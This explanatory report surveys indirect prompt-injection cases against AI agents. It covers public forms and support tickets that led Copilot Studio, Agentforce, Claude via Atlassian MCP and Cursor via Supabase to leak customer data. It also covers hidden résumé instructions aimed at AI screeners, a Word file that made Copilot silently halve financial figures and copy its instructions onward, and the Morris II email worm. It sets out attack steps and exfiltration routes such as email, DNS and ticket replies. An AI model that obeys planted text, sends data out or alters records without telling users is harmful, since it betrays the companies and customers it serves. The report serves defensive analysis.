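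## Public forms and support tickets that become internal records

A stranger can add text to a company's internal repositories by filling in a public web form, without sending a file or knowing any employee's address. Most companies have a form for requesting a quote or reporting a fault. When a visitor submits it, software saves the answers as a new row in a SharePoint list, a customer database or a ticket system.

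Suppose Joan Petty asks a furniture company for a price on 40 chairs. A few days later her record might look like this.

| Field | Content | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Joan Petty | The visitor |
| Comments | Wants a price for 40 chairs, delivered by May | The visitor |
| Region | North | Software, from the postcode |
| Account manager | Tom | The head of sales |
| Notes | Phoned on Tuesday, prefers oak | Tom |

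The database holds the first two columns but usually not the third. Anyone who opens the record sees a page in the company's format, behind the company's login. Google Drive can mark a stranger's document "External" because the document has one owner. Joan's record has several authors, so a single label would be wrong for some of it.

Many companies now want AI agents to read these records because staff cannot keep up. Salesforce, which sells customer databases, says that tens of thousands of people fill in a form on its own website every day. It has about 400 sales development staff to follow up, and in the past they ignored many of these possible customers. Salesforce now gives this work to Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Such an agent therefore mainly reads text written by strangers.

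### An older version of the mistake

Web programmers made a similar mistake with databases long before language models. A website sends its database commands in SQL, a language in which each command is a line of text. A careless program builds the command by pasting in whatever the user typed:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name early, and the database tries to read the rest as part of the command. This customer's name causes only an error message, but an attacker can use the same flaw to add commands, which is called SQL injection.

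Programmers learned to handle typed input carefully, but often only when saving it. In a second-order injection, one program stores the attacker's text safely, and another later takes it from the database and pastes it into a new command. The second program's developer saw no need for care because the text came from the company's own database. Chris Anley, a security researcher at the British firm NGSSoftware, used the term in January 2002 when he announced a paper on SQL injection. Anley (2002) wrote in *New SQL Injection Whitepaper* that at least half of the sites he had audited were open to some form of the attack.

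His colleague Gunter Ollmann extended the idea beyond SQL in 2004. Ollmann's *Second-order Code Injection Attacks* describes a customer who hides malicious code in the personal details of an online account. The website checks these details only lightly because normally only the customer sees them. When a help-desk employee opens the record in a different program, the code runs on the employee's screen. The attacker can speed this up by phoning the support line and asking someone to correct the address. Ollmann notes that help-desk programs often treat such data as "secure or already sanitised".

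Ollmann thought in 2004 that these attacks were unlikely to succeed, partly because the attacker doesn't know what happens to the text after submitting it. Language models make these attacks easier. To attack a database, someone has to guess the names of its tables and write valid SQL, but they can ask an agent for customer records in ordinary English and let it find them.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of a command. They have no equivalent remedy for a language model, which receives its instructions and a customer's comment as one sequence of text.

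### ShareLeak: a comment that became an instruction

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for companies that want to build their own agents. A company can set an agent to start work whenever somebody submits a SharePoint form. Capsule Security, a startup, found that an outsider could take over such an agent by filling in the form, and named the flaw ShareLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describe the attack, which went like this:

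1. The attacker types instructions into the comments field of a public form, written to look like a message from the system that runs the agent.
2. The form submission starts the agent.
3. Copilot Studio joins the comment to the agent's system prompt without cleaning it first.
4. The model takes the comment for genuine instructions from its operator. It looks up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in the SharePoint lists that the company has connected.
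5. The agent emails these details to the attacker through Outlook.

The fake system message worked much like the apostrophe in a SQL injection. It made the model treat the customer's text as finished and what followed as a command. No employee had to open the form or ask the agent anything.

One of Microsoft's safety checks flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's tests, but the email still went out. The data-loss-prevention rules did not stop it either, because the agent sent it with an Outlook function it had permission to use. Carter Rees, who leads AI at Reputation, told VentureBeat that the model had become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

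### The argument over Microsoft's patch

Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, according to VentureBeat. Microsoft took eleven days to confirm it and had patched it by January 15, 2026. The public record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), followed a week later under the identifier CVE-2026-21520. Microsoft gave the flaw 7.5 out of 10 on the CVSS scale but rated it critical on its own scale, according to STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attackers using the flaw. CSO Online reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw itself and that customers did not have to do anything.

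Capsule published its findings on April 15, 2026, the day it launched its product. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that the product checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. VentureBeat's headline the same day suggested that the patch had failed, and the news site Claw Times then wrote that it "didn't hold".

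The published evidence does not support this. VentureBeat reported that the leak happened during Capsule's testing but gave no date, and Capsule had found the attack seven weeks before Microsoft patched it. Most likely, the safety check raised its warning and the data still leaked, both before the patch.

VentureBeat's more modest claim, that patches alone cannot remove this kind of flaw, is better founded. Public sources don't describe what Microsoft changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now separates form text from instructions or only blocks Capsule's version of the attack. VentureBeat advises companies to check their logs from November 24 to January 15 for signs of theft. Starting earlier would be better, since the flaw presumably existed before Capsule found it.

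Microsoft filed ShareLeak as command injection, a category similar to SQL injection. The standard description of that category is that software fails to neutralise "special elements" in a command. A program can look for SQL's short list of special characters, but English has no such list because any sentence can be an instruction.

The same record rates the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to integrity as none. This is correct under the scale's rules, because the attack stole data and altered none. But the attack began with a failure of integrity, when an anonymous visitor wrote text that the agent took to be part of its own instructions.

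### PipeLeak and Salesforce's repeated repairs

PipeLeak is Capsule's name for a similar flaw in Agentforce. The attacker puts instructions in a public form for new leads, which creates a record in the customer relationship management (CRM) database. When an employee later asks the agent to review that lead, the agent follows the instructions. It retrieves other leads with a function called GetLeadsInformation and emails them to the attacker. Capsule found no limit on how many leads the agent would send. "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM," its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat. The employee saw no sign that the agent had sent any data out.

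Salesforce accepted that the agent had followed planted instructions, but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", according to CSO Online. Companies could already turn on a setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Paz objected that with a person approving every step, "it's not really an agent". Capsule also argued that the default settings were the problem. This is a stronger point, because many customers never change them.

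Salesforce then moved some way towards Capsule's position. Claw Times reported that, after VentureBeat's article appeared, a spokesperson said Salesforce had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default when agents send email. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also lists both flaws as fixed. Unlike Microsoft, Salesforce had not assigned a CVE identifier when Capsule published, so customers who follow only public vulnerability lists could have missed PipeLeak.

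PipeLeak was the second of three published attacks on Agentforce through the same kind of form.

| Attack | Published by | Way out | Salesforce's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Noma, September 2025 | A web address on an approved domain that had expired | Enforced a list of trusted addresses |
| PipeLeak | Capsule, April 2026 | Email sent by the agent | Human confirmation by default |
| SalesBleed | Zenity, September 2026 | DNS lookups | Closed a gap in the filter for addresses |

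The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attacker in ForcedLeak could buy the expired domain for as little as $5. PipeLeak needed no web address, so the list of trusted addresses did not affect it.

SalesBleed got past that list by a different method. Before a computer can contact a server, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate the server's name into a numerical address. An attacker who owns a domain can see lookups for names under it, and can therefore receive stolen text that has been put into one of those names. In its planted instructions, Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026 and Salesforce finished fixing it on August 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. Security testers also use DNS to get data out of ordinary databases. NetSPI's *Exploiting Second Order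 SQL Injection with Stored Procedures* describes how the security firm did this through a feature that exported reports to Excel.

Each repair addressed one route by which data could leave, as Microsoft's repairs did after EchoLeak and ReLeak. The lead form stayed open to everyone because it exists to let strangers write in.

### A support ticket at Atlassian

Support tickets are harder to protect than lead forms because the customer expects an answer in the same place. In Atlassian's Jira Service Management, a widely used ticket system, customers report problems through a portal, and engineers handle the reports in the same software the company uses for internal work.

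In May 2025 Atlassian launched a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI applications with other software. The server let engineers ask an assistant such as Claude to summarise a ticket, draft a reply or search their company's Jira records. The assistant worked with the engineer's permissions.

A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through a support ticket in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They posed as an outside customer and submitted a ticket with instructions in the text. When a support engineer had Claude process it, Claude collected internal data that the customer had no right to see and wrote it into the ticket, where the customer could read it. The attacker never touched Atlassian's MCP server directly.

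Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer attack that they did not carry out. A criminal takes over a business partner's email account and files a feature request. When a product manager uses AI to answer it, instructions planted in the request make the AI add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to what looks like an internal page. An engineer clicks the link the next day and downloads malware. Many steps have to go right, but employees who would hesitate over a link in a customer's email would probably click one in a comment on their own project.

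In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear whether Atlassian had responded with a fix. He doubted that there was much it could fix, since one server let the assistant read private data, read strangers' text and post public replies. Atlassian has since added a control that, it says, lets administrators stop AI agents from reading chosen Jira projects or documents through the MCP server, even when the employee may read them. This limits what an attacker could steal with a planted instruction. The control does not cover agents that sign in with an API token, a kind of password for programs, or MCP servers that other people have built.

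Some companies also connect Zendesk, another support system, to Jira, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes how Zenity used this route to reach the coding assistant Cursor. By the time a developer gives such a ticket to an assistant, it looks like any other bug in the team's queue, even though no employee chose to add it.

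### A developer's assistant with full database rights

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis published a test that used an app built on Supabase, a database service for app developers. Customers could send support messages through the app. It used row-level security, which limits the rows of a table each user can see, so customers could read only their own tickets.

The developer in the test asked Cursor, which was connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contained instructions, and Cursor followed them. It read a private table of access keys for other services and added the table's contents to the ticket as a new message. The customer who wrote the ticket could then read the keys.

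The row-level rules had no effect on Cursor because it connected under a role called service_role. General Analysis wrote that this role "bypasses all row-level security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). Supabase disputed this in September, writing in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the rules "remain fully enforced", though the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this test. The two statements are compatible because the database applied its rules, and the rules exempt this role. The rules then worked as the developer intended and let the customer read every message in his own ticket, including the one with the keys.

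Supabase's software already wrapped the results of each database query in a notice telling the model not to follow commands inside them. The company tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and also experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase mainly advised keeping AI agents away from databases with real customers' data and giving them test copies instead.

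That is good advice for a developer trying out a new feature, but it does not help a support engineer, who has to answer real customers. Supabase also conceded that many people building apps with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. It knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

### The reply carries the data out

In EchoLeak, the hard part was getting data past Microsoft's filters, which the attackers did by hiding it in the address of an image. The attackers in the ticket cases did not need images, links or a server of their own. The assistant wrote a message into the ticket, and the customer signed in and read it, both of which are normal in a support system.

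A security team watching the network would have trouble noticing anything unusual. The assistant contacts Jira or the company's own database, as it does all day, and the outsider's browser connects to the support portal like any customer's. Filters that strip outside images and links from the model's answers don't help, because the answers contain none. To catch the leak, the company would have to read each reply and know that this customer should not have the information in it.

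Email has the same weakness when an agent answers it. In 2025 Zenity built a replica of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. Anyone could start the agent by emailing it. Zenity sent it an email with planted instructions, and the agent replied with customer data, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). In the company's mail log, the reply would look like an ordinary answer to an email. Zenity's write-up, *AgentFlayer*, advises companies to restrict who can trigger an agent.

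### Which permission to remove

The agents in these four cases had different kinds of authority. For each, the table lists one permission whose removal would have stopped the leak as the researchers demonstrated it.

| Case | What the agent could do | Permission to remove |
|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak | Read connected customer lists and send email through Outlook | Sending email outside the company |
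| PipeLeak | Read lead records in bulk and send email | Reading leads other than the one under review |
| Atlassian | Whatever the support engineer could do through the MCP server | Posting in tickets that customers can read |
| Supabase | Read and change every table in the database | Writing to the database |

Write permission is the easiest to give up in the Supabase case, because a developer who wants a list of tickets doesn't need to change anything. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, and Willison notes that this mode closes the route the data took to the attacker. Supabase still treats prompt injection as its main concern in read-only mode, since the assistant can read private data and may have other ways to pass it on.

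To guard against ShareLeak, VentureBeat suggests letting agents email only addresses within the company. This suits an agent that passes enquiries to the right department, but it would stop an agent that answers customers from emailing them.

Restricting who the agent can email would be less useful against PipeLeak, because a sales agent has to email leads and the attacker is a lead. The attacker enters the email address on the form, so a rule that allowed email only to the person in the record would let the stolen data through. Restricting what the agent can read works better. The agent doesn't need other customers' records to review Joan Petty's request for 40 chairs. With that restriction, though, an employee could no longer ask the agent to compare this week's leads.

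The Atlassian case is the hardest, because a support desk has to reply. Cato recommends a rule that blocks or raises an alert whenever an assistant tries to create, add or edit anything, and it sells a product that enforces such rules. Willison more narrowly suggests having a person confirm any reply that an outsider might see before the assistant posts it. The engineer would keep most of the benefit, since reading a drafted reply takes less time than writing one.

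Confirmation works only if the person reads the request. Supabase warns that people get tired of approving every action, and that the dangerous part of a request may be off screen. A support engineer who has approved 60 harmless summaries in a day may well approve the next one without scrolling.

Preventing data from leaving the company also doesn't prevent harm to its internal records. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Zenity showed an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's earlier assistant, through the forms that turn a customer's complaint into a case record. The planted text had no effect until an employee's question led the assistant to retrieve it. According to Zenity, it could then make the assistant corrupt or alter records. The next employee to open a changed record would see an entry in the company's own database, last edited by its assistant.

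## Job applications with hidden text for AI screeners

The attacks on AI assistants described so far were demonstrations by security researchers. Job applicants use the same technique on real employers, hiding text in their résumés in the hope that screening software will rate them more highly. Recruiting companies have found many thousands of such résumés, but there is much less evidence about how often the trick works.

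### From the upload form to the score

An applicant usually uploads a PDF or Word file through a form on the employer's careers page. The file goes into an applicant tracking system, a database of candidates. Products differ, but the next steps are roughly these:

1. Software extracts the text from the file.
2. A parser sorts the text into fields such as skills, experience and education.
3. Simple rules compare the fields with the job's requirements.
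4. A language model scores, ranks or summarises the candidates for a recruiter.

Hidden text gets through at the first step, when a program extracts the text from the résumé. A PDF stores characters with their font, size, colour and position. The program that displays the page uses all of this, but the extraction program usually keeps little more than the characters. A recruiter can't see white words on a white page, words in one-point type or words placed beyond the page's edge, but the model receives them in the same form as the rest of the résumé.

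Hiding text in résumés is older than language models. Applicants used to paste whole job descriptions into their résumés in white text to fool systems that counted keywords, according to *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026). Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup thought this worked to a degree, and guessed that it might explain 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one (Fortune, 2024). Some applicants now hide instructions to the model instead of keywords.

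### How many résumés contain hidden text

The most quoted figure from 2025 also comes from ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States. Max Leaming, its head of data analytics, said that the company detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. The figure appeared in *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. Leaming then told Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, that the 10% applied to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that the share of all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". He did not explain in either article what the software counts as hidden text.

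Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles some 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a hidden-text trick. In its own survey of 1,200 US job seekers, however, 41% admitted to using hidden text. The two figures are compatible only if most of those people did it rarely, or if many of them understood the question loosely and counted ordinary tailoring for AI filters. The 1% estimate is the better guide to what employers receive.

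The most careful count comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics and the recruiting company hireEZ. The researchers searched 196,682 résumés from 2019 to 2025. Their software looked for text that a person could not see, such as type smaller than four points or nearly the same colour as the background. GPT-5 then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation or an accident. The software flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

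Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 86% of the flagged résumés were real cases, which would bring the rate down to about 0.9%. They still call their figure a lower bound, because the software must also miss some. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, but that sample is too small to settle the matter. Up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still contain hidden text, which would make the true share several times larger.

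In the part of the data that goes back furthest, the share of résumés with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the trick. The number of these résumés on hireEZ's matching service still grew, because applications grew faster than the rate fell.

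More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords or claims, most often lists of skills, rather than instructions to a model. By the study's percentages, about 140 résumés contained instructions, or 7 in every 10,000 studied. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's announcement of the study, describes all the flagged résumés, 1% of the total, as containing concealed instructions, which overstates how common this newer practice is.

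Hidden keywords probably work better for an applicant than hidden commands. A parser that extracts skills and experience may discard a command to the model, but it will list a hidden programming language as a skill. The hidden claim then works like the planted falsehoods in the retrieval experiments, which models adopted without being told to.

### Whether it changes the ranking

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked. They had no records of hiring decisions, and they did not want to interfere with real applications.

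*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a model ranked ten synthetic résumés against a job description for an IT support specialist. Over 100 rounds, the researchers added one sentence to one résumé and compared its new rank with the old one. The sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to put the candidate first. In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, half had ten years and half had five.

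The table shows the average number of places gained and, in brackets, how often the résumé moved up at all.

| Candidate and added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal candidates, praise | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| Equal candidates, order | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool, praise | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool, order | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |

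With DeepSeek-V3.2, weaker candidates outrank stronger ones more often than Baxi and colleagues suggest when they conclude that this can happen "occasionally." The weaker candidates start in tenth place at worst and rise 6.5 places on average, so on average they must end up above at least half of the five stronger candidates.

The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it was close to zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the added sentence. The rate among real applicants is 1%, far below that level.

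The experiment covers one job, one short template and two models. The added sentence was not visually hidden, though this matters little because the text extracted for a model does not include the colour of the words.

Newer and larger models are better at resisting hidden instructions. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers containing such instructions. The grades from most leading models barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long instructions at the beginning or middle of longer papers, and GPT-4o mini raised its grades by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Even the resistant models' responses almost never mentioned the hidden instructions, so an examiner would not have learned of the attempt. Grading papers is similar to screening résumés, but a recruiting company that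 screens millions of résumés also has a financial reason to use a small, cheap model.

Applicants' own accounts are harder to evaluate. A psychology graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé and six from about 30 with hidden prompts. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but she sent the two batches at different times, and newspapers are less likely to feature people for whom the trick did nothing. Fame Razak, a consultant in London, got five interview invitations within days of adding hidden instructions, and at least one recruiter found them and rejected him.

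Recruiting companies doubt that hidden text works. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been reasonable two years earlier and were now "incredibly slim", and recruiters interviewed for Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that the tricks don't influence hiring software. Recruiters know their systems, but they also have a reason to discourage applicants from trying to trick them.

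Many résumés may never reach a language model. The Star cites a World Economic Forum figure that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank applicants, while Dodds gives a similar figure for "some kind of automated system", which would include plain keyword searches. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* reports that only 25% of hiring managers in Greenhouse's survey said they use AI to screen applicants.

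### What simple countermeasures achieve

The simplest remedy is to give the model only what a person can see. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) notes that employers can strip a file's formatting or re-render it before any model ranks it. One British recruiter found a hidden instruction just by turning all the text black.

Zhang and colleagues automated the comparison. Their second detector gives a vision model an image of the page and the extracted text, and asks what appears only in the text. About 93% of its alarms were correct, but it took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent for the rule-based detector.

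General-purpose filters did far worse on the same material. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, PromptArmor caught seven and PromptGuard caught five. DataSentinel caught 87, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. These tools look for instructions, but a hidden list of skills looks like ordinary résumé text.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared several defenses on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained hidden or visible instructions. With no defense, every attack succeeded. Deleting phrases that looked like instructions left 61% of attacks working, and removing invisible text left 33% working. All the filters together still let 17% through, because they missed visible instructions that had been reworded. Putting the résumé in a marked block and telling the model never to follow instructions inside it stopped every attack.

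That last result comes from the design of the test, because Barach replaced the language model with a simple program written to ignore instructions inside the block. Barach acknowledges that a real model would obey such a rule only imperfectly, as the models tested by Guo and Wei did. The filter results are more informative because they depend on the text.

Barach also describes a dilemma for the applicant. Rewording an instruction gets it past a filter for suspicious phrases, but hiding it triggers a check for hidden text, regardless of its wording. An applicant who wants to avoid both checks must reword the instruction and leave it where a recruiter can read it. The argument does not hold for a false claim, such as ten years of experience, which looks normal in plain view and which an employer can catch only by verifying it.

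An employer that automatically rejects every résumé flagged for hidden text would turn away some honest people. In a hand-checked sample of résumés that only the rule-based detector had flagged, 40% were false alarms, such as decorative text or fragments left by conversion software. Leaming adds that recruiters or résumé services may insert hidden text without the applicant's involvement. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, along with the evidence.

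### Hidden instructions on the public web

Web pages offer the best comparison, because researchers can search them in bulk. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions, reviewed the matches, and added some pages from two other search services. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions, some with more than one purpose.

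| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, a source or a person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The promotional group includes 48 instructions that favour job candidates. The 13 attempts at theft are a poor estimate of how often thieves try, because a phrase search misses carefully worded attempts and a public crawl contains no company email.

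To test how often the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, although some of that difference arose because long HTML pages overloaded smaller models. The small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the loss of the HTML code, which shows that a passage was hidden. Résumé software that extracts plain text loses the same information.

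Google searched a similar archive and found much the same mix of pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI readers, with little sophisticated theft. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no totals. Ordinary businesses also try to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

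A smaller number of cases are plainly criminal. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* includes examples of financial fraud and the theft of access keys. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real reviewer. Unit 42 rates recruitment manipulation as medium severity, below fraud and data theft.

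### An attack that takes no data

Most of the fixes in the earlier cases stopped data from leaving the company, so they do nothing against an applicant who wants a better score. Even a screener that could only read one résumé and write one score would still be vulnerable, because the applicant is trying to change that score.

Having the model score each résumé separately may help more. In the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, the model read all ten résumés together, so one applicant's sentence could affect how it judged the rest. With separate scoring, the sentence could raise only its own author's score. That would still be unfair, because any place the applicant gained would be taken from someone else. Baxi and colleagues suggest extra scrutiny for candidates near the cut-off, where a small change in score can decide who gets an interview.

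The evidence stays in the résumé under the applicant's name, so an employer, unlike a victim of data theft, can scan old files whenever its detectors improve. Applicants also risk losing the job they want. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. Not everyone considers hidden text cheating. Razak argued that if recruiters may use AI to screen CVs, applicants may use it too, and Leaming declined to call the practice malicious.

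The recruiter knows that the applicant wrote the résumé, but the score appears in the company's system as the company's own assessment, with nothing beside it to show that a line of white text helped produce it. The same could happen with a supplier's bid if a purchasing department asked an AI assistant to compare offers. A supplier has the same motive as an applicant and often much more money at stake.

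## A Word document that copies its instructions into new documents

Hidden text in a résumé stays in that résumé, but an AI assistant can copy hidden text from a stranger's document into a new one. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated this with Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, published on July 28, 2026, while the method still worked. His test file made Copilot falsify a financial report and copy the file's hidden instructions into it. That report then had the same effect on the next one. Måløy reports no attacks on real companies, and he did not publish the wording of his instructions.

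### What the hidden text made Copilot do

In Måløy's illustration, an employee preparing a financial report downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts. Someone has broken into the website, and the file contains hidden instructions. She attaches the file in Word and asks Copilot to draft the report. Copilot can then treat the hidden instructions as part of her request.

According to The Hacker News, the instructions in the test had two parts. The first told Copilot to change the report, and Copilot halved every financial figure in it. The second told Copilot to copy all the instructions into the new file and hide them, and Copilot added them near the end in white eight-point type. Copilot didn't tell the user about either change.

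The instruction to copy the text was disguised as a rule about source tracking and readability. Cato's researchers used a similar disguise in ReLeak, which they began reporting to Microsoft the day after Måløy published.

Halving every figure does not change the ratios between them. If revenue of 8 million and costs of 6 million become 4 million and 3 million, the profit margin is still 25%, and a reader who only checks the percentages will find nothing wrong. But a finance director would notice that half the revenue was missing, so an attacker who wanted the change to last would probably alter one figure by a few per cent instead.

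### Why white text reaches the model

Word files, like PDF résumés, store the colour and size of the text separately from the characters. Måløy found that Word strips out both before it sends the text to the language model, so the model receives white text in the same form as any other text.

Dropping the formatting makes sense for most documents, since formatting takes up space in the model's input and rarely changes the meaning. But it means an employee who checks a file before attaching it sees less text than the model does. Copilot can still format what it writes, so it could hide the instructions again in the new report.

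Word's Document Inspector searches a file for hidden data. *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, a post by Smith on the blog of the security company Gridinsoft, reports that the tool finds text in Word's own "Hidden" font style but misses white text on a white background. To reveal such text, Smith suggests making a copy, selecting all the text and setting the font colour to Automatic, or exporting the file as plain text. Either takes a minute for one file, but few people would do it for every source of every draft.

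### How Copilot can choose the file itself

The employee does not have to attach the malicious file, because Work IQ, the system that finds relevant work material for Copilot, can search her OneDrive for sources. In one of Måløy's tests, Work IQ was looking for a quarterly report and found the malicious market analysis. Copilot used the analysis even though it was outside the folder that held the other sources.

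An outsider still has to get the file into the employee's OneDrive. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* quotes Måløy as saying that the attacker only needs to share a document with the victim. But a file shared from another company's Microsoft 365 account normally stays in that account, so the employee would usually have to save a copy before the automatic route could work. People routinely save copies of documents they expect to need again.

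Work IQ also has to select the file as relevant. Chang and colleagues had to tune their planted emails to get unrelated instructions into the search results, but a market analysis is already relevant to a financial report. The attacker only has to choose a subject that the company writes about.

Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, which increases the exposure. Suppose one in every hundred files that Copilot might pick contains the instructions. A draft based on one file would then include them 1% of the time. For a draft based on 20 files picked at random, the chance is

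1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. The employee could review one attachment before starting, but she can't review 20 files that Copilot selects after she has made her request.

Microsoft is extending this kind of automatic selection to other software. *Work IQ* (Pialorsi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, introduces a retrieval tool that gives agents material from a user's work. Any agent that uses the tool could receive an infected report, although Måløy tested only Copilot in Word.

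### The second report

Måløy then started a new session and gave Copilot only the infected first-quarter report, without the original market analysis. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the hidden instructions to that file too.

The errors could compound. Suppose revenue was 8 million in both quarters and Copilot halves every figure it writes, including those it takes from the earlier report.

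| | True figure | First-quarter report | Second-quarter report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | 8 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| Second-quarter revenue | 8 million | | 4 million |

A reader of the second report would think revenue had doubled when it had not changed. In the test by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Eve's false figures could survive in a memo after she deleted her report, but they were old figures that somebody might repeat. Måløy's instructions also change new figures that the attacker has never seen.

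Måløy calls the technique a worm. Unlike the Morris worm of 1988, which ran on each computer it reached and searched for the next one, a Word file with hidden text does nothing by itself. Smith notes that receiving, previewing or opening the infected document had no effect in Måløy's test. The language model copies the hidden text only when someone asks Copilot to draft or edit something and the infected file is among the sources, so each new copy requires someone to use Copilot again.

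How far the instructions spread depends on how often people reuse documents. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, and the same idea works here:

R = n × p,

where n is the average number of later Copilot drafts that use an infected file as a source, and p is the share of those drafts into which Copilot copies the instructions. As an invented example, take a report that feeds three later drafts, with copying that works half the time. R is then 1.5, so ten infected files lead to 15 more, and those to about 22. If better filters cut p to a quarter, R falls to 0.75 and the worm dies out, even though the attack still works one time in four. A filter too weak to stop an attack on one chosen employee might therefore be good enough to stop a worm.

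The value of n varies a great deal. A one-off memo may never become a source, while this year's accounts may be used for next year's budget, the board report and the bank presentation. Employees also spread the text without AI. Someone who saves last quarter's report under a new name and types over it keeps the white paragraph at the end.

### Morris II, the email version

Researchers had already built a worm out of a prompt. Morris II, published in 2024, targeted email assistants that use RAG to write messages. The attacker sends an email containing a prompt that makes the model repeat the prompt in its output. The assistant stores the email, and when it later retrieves the email to write a reply, the reply also contains the prompt. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process repeats.

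The researchers tested the prompt on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. The worm could collect names, phone numbers and credit card details from emails and send spam through the assistants it infected.

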